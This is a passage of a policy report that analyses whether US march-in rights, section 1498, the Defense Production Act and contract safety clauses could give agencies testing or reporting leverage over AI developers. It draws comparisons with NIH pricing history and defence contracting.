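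#### Keeping partners

Some officials worry that companies will stop licensing publicly funded inventions if the government might later give competitors access to them. GAO interviewed officials at agencies that helped draft the price guidance, and some opposed including price for this reason. In 2019, after consulting interested groups, NIST also concluded that unclear march-in rules were creating "market uncertainty".

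This is good evidence of what officials believe, but it is much less certain whether companies would withdraw. ASPE (2024), the policy research office at HHS, notes that little direct evidence exists about the effects of march-in because no agency has tried it.

#### The value of a threat

March-in could still work without an agency using it, if owners license or develop their inventions to avoid a proceeding. Several people told GAO that the power is valuable for this reason, and officials at the Defense Department, NASA and NIH had expressed similar views in 2009. The regulation also allows for bargaining, since an agency may use the informal consultation to consider alternatives to march-in.

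CellPro offers some support, because the rival device's owner had to wait before it could stop sales of the Ceprate system. Xtandi is a counterexample, since years of petitions did not persuade its sellers to lower the US price to the level in other countries. The threat must also have weakened with each refusal, because a company's lawyers can tell it that no agency has used march-in rights in more than 45 years.

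Agencies refused the petitions for several reasons. Their narrow reading of the Act explains most of the refusals in the price cases, and their wish to keep commercial partners probably encouraged that reading. March-in was also slow and its grounds were hard to prove, which made it less attractive even when a petitioner had a good argument.

### What march-in could reach in an AI system

Among US patents applied for from 2000 to 2024, GAO counted 129,643 that disclosed federal support, and 13,720 of them involved computer technology. Some of the computer patents cover methods that AI developers could use, such as ways to train a model or run it more cheaply.

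March-in covers only patented inventions, so it does not apply to a model's weights, training data or unpublished code. Companies also choose what to patent. One researcher cited by GAO estimates that only half of firms that do research patent their innovations, and that some avoid patenting the most important ones because patents expire. An AI developer worried about march-in could keep a new training method secret, unless it had to report the method to a funding agency.

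GAO notes that the Act may not apply to agreements called "other transactions", which the Defense Department has used with leading AI developers. An agency that wanted march-in rights under such an agreement would have to negotiate them. Also, an invention that a company had already made with private money does not become a subject invention just because an agency later buys the product.

The most likely case would involve a university. Suppose researchers use a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant to invent a cheaper method of training large models. Their university patents the method and licenses it exclusively to a developer, whose model then gives criminals effective help in breaking into hospital networks.

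If one of the four grounds applied, NSF could require the first developer to license the training method to a second company. That company would not receive the first developer's weights, code or data, and NSF's testers would learn nothing new about the model. The first developer could keep selling the model, and hospitals might be worse off if the second company used the method to build a similar one with no better safeguards.

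NSF would not need march-in to use the method in its own research, because the Act already gives the government a royalty-free licence to use the invention.

March-in is also poorly suited to other security uses that aim to keep someone out, because it is a power to add licensees. For example, Zhang reports that two people who later joined the administration proposed in an op-ed to use it against Chinese organisations that illegally appropriate federally funded discoveries.

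### The health-or-safety ground

This ground seems the most promising for AI because its wording isn't limited to medicine. An agency could argue that a model that helps people attack hospitals or power stations creates a safety need. The agency would have to establish three things.

It would first need evidence that the need exists. A serious incident might provide that evidence, but an agency might not hear of the incident if its contracts have no reporting terms.

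It would also have to show that the patent's owner and licensees were not reasonably satisfying the need. A developer could point to its filters, its own tests and the accounts it had banned. Officials would have to judge whether those safeguards were reasonable, probably without access to the system. They could request relevant information during the consultation, but the regulation gives them no power to inspect a model.

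The hardest requirement to meet is that action must be "necessary to alleviate" the need, and the action the statute allows is a licence. A dangerous model might need better safeguards or a halt to its use, and a licence provides neither. As with NIH and Fabrazyme, the agency's power would not change the cause of the harm.

March-in rights would fit a patented safety technique much better. Suppose a university used a federal grant to invent a reliable way to detect when an AI agent is hiding its actions from its operators. It licenses the technique to one developer, which refuses to share it with others who want it and have no good substitute. An agency could argue that wider use is necessary for safety. It could also limit the compulsory licence to monitoring AI systems, because the statute allows licences for particular fields of use.

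Even then, the agency could not make other developers adopt the technique. It would also have to show that no reasonable alternative existed, which might be hard in a field where researchers publish many competing methods. If the useful details were in unpublished code, the new licensees would have to work them out themselves.

The terms of a compulsory licence must be "reasonable under the circumstances". An agency might try to use this wording to attach safety conditions, such as a test before each release, but these would bind the new licensee and not affect the original developer's product. The public-use ground could support a similar approach, but someone would first have to write a federal regulation requiring a particular safeguard.

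March-in may be most useful for AI safety as a bargaining tool. During the informal consultation, an agency could offer not to proceed if the developer let outside experts test its model. The developer might agree if the patent were valuable and it believed the agency would otherwise proceed. Neither condition is likely to hold for a leading developer that relies mainly on its own trade secrets.

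A proceeding could also give officials some information about how a developer uses an invention. But the regulation generally bars agencies from disclosing such evidence outside the government without the owner's consent, so outside testers an agency would want to consult might never see it.

### A proceeding compared with the life of a model

Leading developers usually replace their main models within about a year, and often sooner. An agency may take 300 days before a decision, which would use up most of that time. A hearing could add months, and an appeal could add years if it moved as slowly as the data-rights disputes in the same court.

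If an agency wrote to a university on 1 March 2027 about the method used to train a newly released model, and every step took the full time allowed, with a three-month hearing, the decision would come in late March 2028. The owner could then appeal, and under the present regulation no one would receive a licence until the appeals were over. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model at least once.

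Patents generally last 20 years from the application date, much longer than models do. A licence granted in 2030 could still help companies use a patented monitoring technique if developers continued to rely on it.

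## Other reserve powers over private technology and how often they are used

March-in is one of several powers the US government has over technology it does not own. Agencies use some of the others every day and have not used the rest for decades. Four of the powers below come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence.

| Power | Trigger | What it compels | What the company gets | Record |
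|---|---|---|---|---|
| March-in | One of four findings about a federally funded invention | A patent licence for someone else | Reasonable terms | Never used |
| Section 1498 | The government, or a contractor acting for it, uses a patent or copyright without permission | Nothing, but the owner can't stop the use | Reasonable compensation, through a lawsuit | Regular in defence, rare for drugs since the 1960s |
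| Atomic Energy Act licences | The invention is of primary importance to atomic energy | A patent licence | Reasonable royalty | No known licence |
| Clean Air Act licences | A company cannot meet certain emission standards without the patent | A patent licence, ordered by a court | Reasonable terms set by the court | No known licence |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | The President considers them necessary or appropriate for national defence | The company fills the government's order first | The contract price | Routine |
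| Same Act: compelled contracts and allocation | As above, plus a finding of scarcity to control the civilian market | The company accepts new work or distributes goods as directed | The price of the goods or work | Rare since the Korean War, except in the pandemic |
| Same Act: information gathering | Officials need the information to administer the Act | Reports, records and inspections | Nothing | Used for AI from 2023 to 2025 |
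| Same Act: financial incentives | A shortfall in something essential to national defence | Nothing | Purchases, loans or subsidies | Frequent |

### Using a patent first and paying later

A federal agency can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the owner cannot get an injunction against the government or a contractor working with its consent, and can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for compensation, usually a royalty.

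Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* recounts that Congress created this right to compensation in 1910 because a court rule had left many owners without a remedy. Many federal contracts now include the government's consent in advance, so a defence contractor can use a patented part without any official deciding to override the patent. The law also covers copyrights, and the government sometimes uses this power by accident. Bitmanagement and 4DD, for example, sued under the law after agencies copied their software too widely.

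O'Connor (2019), a law professor, distinguishes section 1498 from compulsory licences such as march-in. Section 1498 lets the government supply itself or give products to the public outside the market, while a compulsory licence lets another company sell to ordinary customers.

In the late 1950s and 1960s, the military's medical buyers used section 1498 to buy cheap generic versions of patented drugs, including the antibiotic tetracycline from Italian manufacturers. O'Connor regards some accounts of the law's past uses as misinformation, so campaigners and their opponents still disagree about how strong a precedent this is.

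In the best-known later episode, the government only threatened to use its power. After the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, it wanted a large stock of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson raised the possibility of buying generic versions instead. Bayer cut its price from about $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents, and the government bought from Bayer.

Campaigners have since asked agencies to use the law against high drug prices. KEI lists several requests, including a 2015 letter from Senator Bernie Sanders to the Department of Veterans Affairs about hepatitis C drugs and a 2018 call from 18 members of the House. By May 2024 no agency had adopted the idea, according to Senate testimony by Mossoff (2024), a law professor.

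Susan Braden, a former judge of the Court of Federal Claims, and Joshua Kresh argue in *Section 1498(A) is Not a Rx to Reduce Drug Prices* (2022) that the law does not extend this far. In another article that year, they point out that a court refused to apply section 1498 to infringing medical splints because their sale was not "for" the government. By their reading, reducing spending by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, would not count as government use either.

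The same limit would matter for AI. Suppose a company used private money to invent and patent a way to detect when an AI agent hides its actions. An agency could start using the method on its own systems immediately and pay later. It probably could not authorise every other developer to build the method into consumer products, because that use would be for the developers and their customers.

Section 1498 might also help an agency that already has a copy of a model's weights but whose licence is too narrow to let it test them. If copyright protects weights, which is unsettled, the developer could not use copyright to stop the agency from making extra copies, although the developer could claim compensation and perhaps breach of contract. Like march-in, section 1498 would not give an agency a copy of secret weights, and it does not require anyone to report incidents or maintain safeguards.

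### Two compulsory licences for other industries

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government may declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention is of primary importance to atomic energy. Companies working in the field can then apply for a licence and pay a reasonable royalty. The provision covers only patents applied for before September 1979, so few patents remain that it could apply to.

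Under the Clean Air Act, a federal court may hold a hearing and order a patent owner to grant a licence on reasonable terms if a company needs the patent to meet certain emission standards and has no reasonable alternative. The Environmental Protection Agency must first ask the Attorney General to take the matter to court, and the Attorney General must certify that the lack of a licence may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

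Neither law appears ever to have led to a licence. The Clean Air Act's conditions are hard to meet all at once, because emission standards often let companies choose how to comply and a single patent is rarely essential.

The Clean Air Act's design could be useful for AI, although neither provision was written for it. If Congress required developers to monitor their AI agents and one company held the patent on the only reliable method, a similar licence would let the others comply. But the safety improvement would come from the monitoring requirement, and the licence would not give officials access to a model or to reports about its failures.

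### Ordering, allocating and asking under the Defense Production Act

A company that receives a priority order under the Defense Production Act must fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Agencies regularly issue these orders, including for software, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. An agency could use one to get access to an AI developer's API ahead of other customers.

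The government would normally get only what other customers get through a priority order. Under the regulations, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An AI developer that never sells its model weights could therefore refuse to deliver them. If its terms forbid attacks on its safeguards, it could also refuse an order to test them that way.

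The power to compel contracts and allocate goods is much broader. The President may allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. A government might try to use this wording to require a safety test before a developer supplies its model to power companies. But to control general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. A dangerous model is not scarce if anyone can rent it, although the chips it runs on might be.

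Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, cited by Rozenshtein. The main exception was the pandemic, when two administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Congress also once let the President requisition property, a power that would have come closest to letting officials take a copy of the weights. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

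In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a dispute over limits on military use. Some experts told the Associated Press that this would be unprecedented. According to Rozenshtein, the department could argue that demanding the existing model without contractual restrictions only changed the terms of sale, and the Act's broad wording on allocation might favour it. He says that making Anthropic retrain the model without its safeguards would be closer to demanding a new product, which the statute does not clearly allow. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days, so no court considered these arguments.

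A government that wanted more safeguards would face the same legal problem, because an order to retrain a model to refuse to help hackers would also be a demand for a new product. An order to give outside testers access would be somewhat easier to defend, because the developer would only have to supply an existing model on different terms.

### The 2023 reporting requirement

The Act's information-gathering power fits AI safety better. When necessary to administer the Act, officials can require reports from any company and inspect its records and premises. The company does not have to hold a government contract or have received public money.

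President Biden used the Defense Production Act in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In January 2024, the administration was about to start collecting the safety test results, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). That September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a proposed rule that would require regular reports.

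President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and the proposed rule apparently never took effect. The revocation left the underlying power in place, so a later President could revive the requirement or extend it to serious incidents.

Such a requirement would still have weaknesses. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is trivial for a leading developer, although the Act also allows prison sentences. Officials must keep most of the information confidential, so they could not freely share test results with outside experts.

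The power also depends on Congress renewing the Act. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, most of the Act's provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts during the lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap spending law, would move the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Congress evidently passed the extension, because officials were still announcing projects under the Act in October 2026.

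A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by August the Senate had no matching bill.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements for AI. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a framework for testing advanced models before release. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not cite the Defense Production Act as its authority. Some people involved had wanted a mandatory scheme, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but under the final wording, the section on the framework cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced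 Artificial Intelligence* warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Developers may not feel free to decline. In July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). A senior defence official has vowed to use export controls and other tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such pressure can work faster than a formal order, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a developer has agreed to. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework, which Conner (2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

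### Why agencies use some powers and leave others idle

With so few powers to compare, and with several differences between them at once, the record can only suggest explanations.

Speed seems to matter a great deal to whether agencies use a power. Agencies can use section 1498 or issue a priority order without a hearing, and they do both regularly. March-in and the two industry licences involve findings, hearings or a court order before anyone receives a licence, and no agency is known to have completed the process. Speed is not enough, though, since the Department of Veterans Affairs could have bought generic hepatitis C drugs without a hearing and did not.

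A power is also easier to use if the agency needs little from the technology's owner. In the 1960s, the military could buy drugs from manufacturers other than the owner. Priority orders do need the company's cooperation, but usually only to deliver something it already sells.

This may also explain why some threats work. Bayer had reason to take the Cipro threat seriously because other companies could make the drug. Only Anthropic could supply Claude or readily retrain it, so the Defense Department's more realistic alternative was to buy from Anthropic's competitors. An agency that wants to test a particular model cannot buy from a competitor instead.

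Emergencies make the most coercive powers easier to justify. Korean War rationing and the pandemic allocations both took place during emergencies, and the anthrax letters made the threat to Bayer's patent easier to defend. Without an emergency, using these powers can provoke strong political opposition. Republicans called Biden's reporting requirement overreach, although it was far milder than the 2026 threat. After that threat, two Democratic senators warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A serious AI incident might give officials a political justification they now lack.

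Presidents need less justification to give companies money. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020. Recent commitments include up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). An agency could attach testing and reporting terms to similar payments for AI, but leading developers can raise far larger sums privately.

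It also matters who bears the burden. When an agency uses a patent under section 1498, it gets the invention, and a central Treasury fund normally pays any court award. Under a priority order, the company's other customers wait. If NIH marched in on a drug patent, it would risk losing research partners, while most of the savings would go to patients and insurers. The hepatitis C drugs are again an exception, because Veterans Affairs would have kept much of the savings.

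The 2023 reporting requirement had most of these advantages. It needed no hearing or compensation, and companies only had to hand over information about their own work. It ended because it rested on one President's order, which the next President could easily revoke. A reporting duty in a contract is harder to undo, since the developer stays bound unless the government releases it or the contract ends. However, the duty binds only companies willing to sign.

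## What studies show about companies' response to conditions on public money

A company can avoid any contract condition by refusing the contract. If the leading AI developers did so, an agency that insisted on testing rights or incident reports would get neither the safeguards nor the models. Opponents have raised this objection to repair rights, march-in rights and price conditions. The evidence comes mainly from medicine and defence, and much of it records what companies say they would do. However, NIH counted its agreements throughout a period in which it imposed a condition and dropped it six years later, so its figures show what companies did.

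### The NIH pricing clause

In 1987 Burroughs Wellcome launched AZT, the first drug found to slow HIV, at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Government scientists had helped develop it, and the price angered Congress and the public. In 1989 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent organisation, adopted a "reasonable pricing" clause for its exclusive licences and its cooperative research agreements with companies.

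The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it, and the public's health and safety needs. NIH could ask an exclusive licensee for confidential evidence of that relationship, but the model licence denied the government any power to set prices. In a report NIH published (1994), industry members of an advisory panel complained that the clause defined no standard of reasonableness and no penalty.

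NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause in April 1995. In NIH's announcement, he said it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without an offsetting benefit to the public. The yearly counts in NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics* seem at first to support his claim.

| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
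| 1989 (clause adopted) | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 (clause dropped) | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

Critics of price conditions cite the total number of CRADAs NIH signed, which nearly quintupled in two years. Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, replies that in 1996 NIH began issuing a new kind of CRADA for research materials, which he argues largely relabelled the material transfer agreements it already used. NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs in 1997, the same number as in the clause's last year.

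Love is right that the new category accounts for most of the jump, but 1997 also had the lowest count of the five years after the clause ended. NIH signed 160 standard agreements in fiscal years 1991 to 1995 and 201 in the next five, a rise of 26%. Even if the clause explained that whole difference, NIH would have lost about eight standard agreements a year because of it, or a fifth of the later annual average.

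It probably explains less. NIH's budget was 44% larger in the later period, so the number of standard agreements per billion dollars fell from 3.2 to 2.8. That measure is rough, because these agreements involve NIH's own laboratories, while most of its budget goes to outside researchers. Biotechnology companies also had more money to spend on research. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Reasonable Pricing Clauses* (2023) notes that an index of their shares rose 374% from 1995 to 2000.

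The number of agreements grew from one in 1985 to 42 in 1989, then stopped growing once the clause arrived. This could mean the clause did harm, but new types of agreement often spread quickly and then level off, and growth did not resume after the clause was dropped. NIH averaged about 39 standard agreements a year from 2001 to 2005.

The later surge in materials agreements is harder to interpret. NIH scientists had reported that some companies would not send them research materials while the clause was in force, so part of the surge could be real cooperation that the clause had blocked. Researchers would need counts of ordinary material transfers before and after 1995 to check this, but NIH's table does not include them.

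The 1994 panels heard that about ten firms were unwilling to sign agreements containing the clause, but they found no decline in the number of agreements. BioWorld's *The Reasonable Pricing Clause Controversy* reports that Barbara McGarey, deputy director of NIH's technology transfer office, warned at the time against concluding from the steady numbers that the clause had no effect. The count gives a minor collaboration the same weight as one that produces a breakthrough drug, so losing a few agreements could have mattered a great deal.

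Some companies accepted the clause when NIH had enough to offer. Bristol-Myers signed an agreement for the cancer drug Taxol, for which NIH had run all the clinical trials needed for approval. Bristol-Myers also licensed the HIV drug ddI under a similar clause and launched it at 30% to 40% below AZT's initial price, according to KEI (2026). KEI, which campaigns for lower drug prices, concedes that any fixed condition will block some agreements.

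### Why technology firms avoid defence work

Data rights threaten a company's control over its technology rather than its revenue from a finished drug, as the pricing clause did. Surveys of defence suppliers address the concern about control more directly.

*Shining a Light on the Defense Department's Industrial Base Problems* (Decker and Sheinbaum, 2024) reports on 859 survey responses, collected in late 2023, from companies that sold to the US government or wanted to. Two thirds (67%) said they would accept government purpose rights, but only 27% would accept unlimited rights (15% among firms backed by venture capital). Government purpose rights already cover outside testing, so an agency that wants only safety tests has little reason to ask for unlimited rights.

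The technology industry as a whole would probably be less willing than the respondents, 87% of whom had already earned federal research money. The researchers recruited partly through networks of firms with small-business research awards. Decker and Sheinbaum also concluded from the written comments that companies did not understand the government's system of rights, so some of the 67% might have answered differently after talking to a lawyer.

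Firms that have stopped selling to the department rarely blame intellectual property. Hyatt and Everhart (2025) sent a questionnaire to roughly 45,000 contractors whose last prime defence contract dated from fiscal years 2015 to 2021. They got usable answers from 679 firms that appeared to have left, although 127 of those were still bidding and had not won anything. When they asked what had put firms off, 81 responses (28%) were about bureaucracy, 74 (26%) were about the burdensome bidding process, and one was about intellectual property.

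That result rests on replies from only about 2% of the contractors, all of which had once accepted a defence contract. A company that refused from the start because of data rights would not be on the mailing list. As Hyatt and Everhart suggest, data rights may matter more to potential newcomers and to firms that stay.

GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) drew on interviews with 12 innovative companies that did not typically sell to the Department of Defense. GAO identified six deterrents, which it did not rank: worries about intellectual property, complexity, delay, unstable budgets, special contract terms and inexperienced contracting staff. One company calculated that preparing a defence proposal took 25 full-time employees a year, while preparing a commercial contract for a similar product took three part-time employees two months.

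More recent work also puts other problems first. For MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), a research firm questioned 1,235 company staff, officials and outside experts in March 2026. Respondents named an inflexible or complex process as the main barrier for newcomers (54%), followed by supply-chain reliability (34%) and contracts that pay a firm's costs (33%). NDIA's *Vital Signs* (2025), from the defence industry's trade association, does list intellectual property among the barriers, along with the cost of complying with regulations.

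Data on new suppliers weakly support the same conclusion. Companies can negotiate intellectual property terms under other transaction agreements, so if those terms were the main obstacle, one might expect many newcomers to enter defence work through these agreements. PW Communications (2026) found that they never accounted for more than 1.8% of new vendors' entries. However, the share may be low because agencies offered newcomers too few of these agreements.

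Intellectual property therefore looks like a real but secondary deterrent for most suppliers. Safety conditions could still deter them without revealing any secrets, because incident reports and tests before each update add to the paperwork that firms complain about most. An agency's lawyers might see no problem with a 40-page reporting form that drives a small supplier away.

### What 51,762 comments can show

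The draft guidance on price and march-in rights drew many more responses than any survey. GAO classified 51,762 comments and found that 91% supported the guidance. But 98% of the comments used one of nine templates, and 42,587 used the same one.

| Type of comment | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from a template | 46,681 | 4,059 |
| Individually written | 656 | 366 |
| Total | 47,337 | 4,425 |

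Of the 1,022 individually written comments, 64% were still supportive. Most supporters wanted cheaper medicines, and they could say so without knowing how a drug company would respond. Their majority is therefore almost no evidence about whether companies would withdraw.

The universities' comments are more relevant to that question because universities negotiate with the companies that license their inventions. All 52 opposed the guidance, and 29 said it could make inventions harder to license. These warnings may be sincere and well informed, but they are predictions. The universities also had a financial reason to overstate the harm, since 32 of them said their technology transfer offices could lose revenue.

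The guidance never took effect, so nobody can check these predictions against what companies did. The comments are useful mainly for showing what opponents chose to stress. GAO read a random sample of 25 opposing comments, and 21 of them said that investors need reliable expectations about what the government will do.

### A simple bargaining model

A company should accept a condition when the contract is worth more to it than the condition costs. The cost has two parts: the work of complying, and the expected loss from disclosure, which is the chance of a damaging disclosure multiplied by the harm it would do. In symbols, the company accepts if

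V > C + p × L

where V is the contract's value to the company, C is the cost of compliance, p is the probability of a damaging disclosure and L is the resulting loss. V is usually far below the contract price, because the company has to spend most of the money on doing the work. It can also include benefits such as experience and later sales.

Suppose a small developer has a $5 million contract to build a model that inspects bridges. It expects $500,000 in profit from the contract and $1.5 million from later customers, so V is $2 million. Suppose also that a frontier company, one that builds the most advanced models, has an agreement worth up to $200 million, like those the Defense Department made with four developers in 2025. If the department spends the full amount and the company keeps 20% as profit, V is $40 million.

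The agency wants independent safety tests. It could ask for a copy of the weights to give to an outside laboratory, or send testers to work on the company's servers. The figures below are invented to show how the model works.

| | Small developer, copy to laboratory | Frontier company, copy to laboratory | Frontier company, tests on its own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the contract (V) | $2 million | $40 million | $40 million |
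| Cost of compliance (C) | $0.3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Chance of damaging disclosure (p) | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Loss if it happens (L) | $20 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $0.4 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Total cost of the condition | $0.7 million | $105 million | $9 million |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

The frontier company refuses to hand over a copy even though its contract is 40 times larger than the small developer's and the laboratory is less likely to leak its model. It would agree only if the chance of a leak were below 0.35%, while the small developer could tolerate 8.5%. The same reasoning may explain why fewer venture-backed firms in Decker and Sheinbaum's survey would accept unlimited rights, since much of their value lies in technology that competitors do not have.

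Testing on the company's own servers costs more to arrange but removes nearly all the risk of disclosure, so the company accepts. If a company refuses, the agency should therefore find out whether the cause is the expected loss from disclosure or the cost of compliance. The agency can reduce the expected loss through better security or a narrower licence, and the cost of compliance by paying for the testers' workspace.

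The result also depends on how much the agency actually spends. If it orders only $20 million of work under the $200 million ceiling, V falls to $4 million, and the company would refuse even the tests on its own servers. If the agency paid the $8 million cost of compliance, the company would accept those tests, because its remaining expected loss would be $1 million.

Companies are much more reluctant to accept conditions that extend beyond the government's own use. If a required test delayed a model's commercial launch and cost the company $50 million in sales, that loss alone would exceed the $40 million. Incident reports can also hurt a company if journalists or people suing it obtain them, so whether a developer will sign depends partly on who may read them.

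A government gets better terms when it controls something the company can't buy elsewhere. In 1983 Bristol-Myers wanted more years of exclusive rights in cisplatin, a cancer drug discovered with a federal grant. According to KEI, the government granted a shorter extension than the company had requested, in return for a 30% price cut and $35 million for research. For AI, the equivalent might be classified data or access to a national laboratory's computers. However, companies can lobby against conditions as well as refuse them. Bristol-Myers and others pressed Congress to remove the legal limit on exclusive rights in federally funded inventions, which it did in 1984.

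### New demands after the money is spent

The model assumes the company knows the condition before it signs. If the agency can add demands later, the company faces what economists call hold-up, in which one side makes an investment it can't recover and the other uses this to obtain better terms.

Suppose the small developer has to spend $4 million adapting its model to the agency's bridges and will receive its $5 million only on delivery. Leaving later sales aside, it expects a profit of $1 million. After it has spent the $4 million, the agency demands wider rights that will cost the firm $3 million in lost business. The firm will be left with a $4 million loss if it refuses and loses the contract, but a $2 million loss if it agrees, so it agrees to terms it would never have accepted at the start.

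A firm that thinks a late demand is possible may turn down the contract, even if the agency would never have made the demand. If the firm sees a 40% chance of the demand, its expected cost is $1.2 million, which is more than its whole profit. If the contract instead included a condition costing $500,000 from the start, the firm would still make $500,000, so it would sign.

Another advantage of fixed terms is that a firm can add the known cost of a test to its bid. It can also raise its bid to cover unknown demands, but it has to guess their cost, and a larger payment on delivery gives the agency more that it can threaten to withhold.

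A signed contract limits what an agency can add later, so the risk to companies comes mainly from vague clauses, renewals and powers outside the contract. The NIH pricing clause was vague, and industry members told the second 1994 panel that their main problem was not knowing when or how the government might intervene in a pricing decision. Most of that panel wanted NIH at least to clarify the wording, though some companies opposed any pricing clause.

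The Commerce Secretary's 2025 letter to Harvard shows how a power outside the contract can create the same worry. The law firm Jones Day, in *Unintended Consequences*, reads the letter as a sign that the administration is willing to use the threat of march-in as leverage for other purposes. A developer could fear that the government would use a broad right to inspect its models "for safety" in the same way. A contract can reduce that fear by listing how the government may use what inspectors learn.

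Companies can also exploit an agency's dependence on them, as the Army found when it tried to buy data rights for the Stryker vehicle. Agreeing on safety terms early therefore protects both the agency and the company.

It is hard to settle every contract term early when nobody knows what a future model will be able to do. NIH had a similar difficulty with licences, because its scientists did not want to promise rights in inventions that did not yet exist. An AI contract could leave the content of the tests open but set who may test, how many days they have before each update, who sees the results and how much the developer must spend. If a new danger required work beyond that amount, the agency would pay for the extra work.

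Waivers can deal with the remaining hard cases. A bill introduced in the House in August 2026 would require reasonable prices for medical products developed with federal support, but would let the health secretary waive the requirement after holding a public hearing and publishing an economic analysis. KEI, which supports the bill, argues that this keeps the condition as the default while saving some agreements it would otherwise prevent. A waiver also doesn't expose the company to new demands later, because it can only reduce what the company has already agreed to do.

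## Safety reporting and inspection clauses in other public contracts and grants

Agencies in other fields have long agreed on safety terms before work starts. If a supplier of helicopter parts finds a crack, its contract requires it to tell the Army, even if the Army has no data licence. Such reporting duties generally apply no matter who paid for the part or owns the drawings.

| Term | Trigger | Deadline | Access for the government | Penalty |
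|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence safety notice (252.246-7003) | Any defect in a critical safety item, or another defect that may cause serious harm | 72 hours, with a written report within 5 working days | Direct contact with subcontractors as needed | None of its own |
| Defence cyber-incident clause (252.204-7012) | An incident affecting protected defence information or critical support | 72 hours | Preserved evidence, plus whatever a forensic analysis needs | None of its own |
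| Inspection of fixed-price supplies (FAR 52.246-2) | Any supplies under the contract | Before acceptance | Inspection and testing, including during manufacture | Rejection, correction, a lower price or the cost of retesting |
| Military system-safety standard (MIL-STD-882E) | The contract orders a safety task | Set by the contract | Hazard analyses and safety assessments | Ordinary remedies for a missing deliverable |
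| NASA's major-breach clause (1852.223-75) | A death, mission failure, $1 million in damage, or a wilful or repeat workplace violation | None stated | Cooperation with an investigation | Up to termination for default |
| Energy Department nuclear safety rules (10 CFR parts 820 and 830) | A breach of the rules, or doubt about a facility's safety analysis | No fixed number of hours | Investigations and inspections | Fines of up to $100,000 a day before inflation |
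| NIH recombinant-DNA guidelines | A significant problem, violation, accident or illness | 30 days, or at once for some exposures | Reports to NIH and public committee minutes | Loss of funding, or prior approval for each project |
| May 2025 order on biological research | A breach of the order or related rules | None stated | Left to a later policy | Loss of current funding and up to 5 years' ineligibility |

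### Reporting a dangerous part

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Notification Requirements for Critical Safety Items* (2007) created the defence safety-notice clause. Its current wording is in the DFARS clause *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023). The surrounding rules changed on 1 February 2026, but the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* kept the clause and its number.

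A "safety impact" is a death, a permanent disability, an injury or illness that needs hospital treatment, the loss of a weapon system, or property damage above $1 million. A critical safety item is a part or piece of equipment whose failure could have such an impact. The contractor must report any departure from the contract's requirements in a critical safety item, even a trivial one. For other parts of a system, it must report only problems that may have a safety impact.

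The contractor must notify the contracting officers within 72 hours of discovering the problem or receiving credible information about it, so it can't wait for proof that, say, a valve sticks. The written report must then summarise the defect, list events in order, identify the affected items as far as the contractor knows them, and name a contact.

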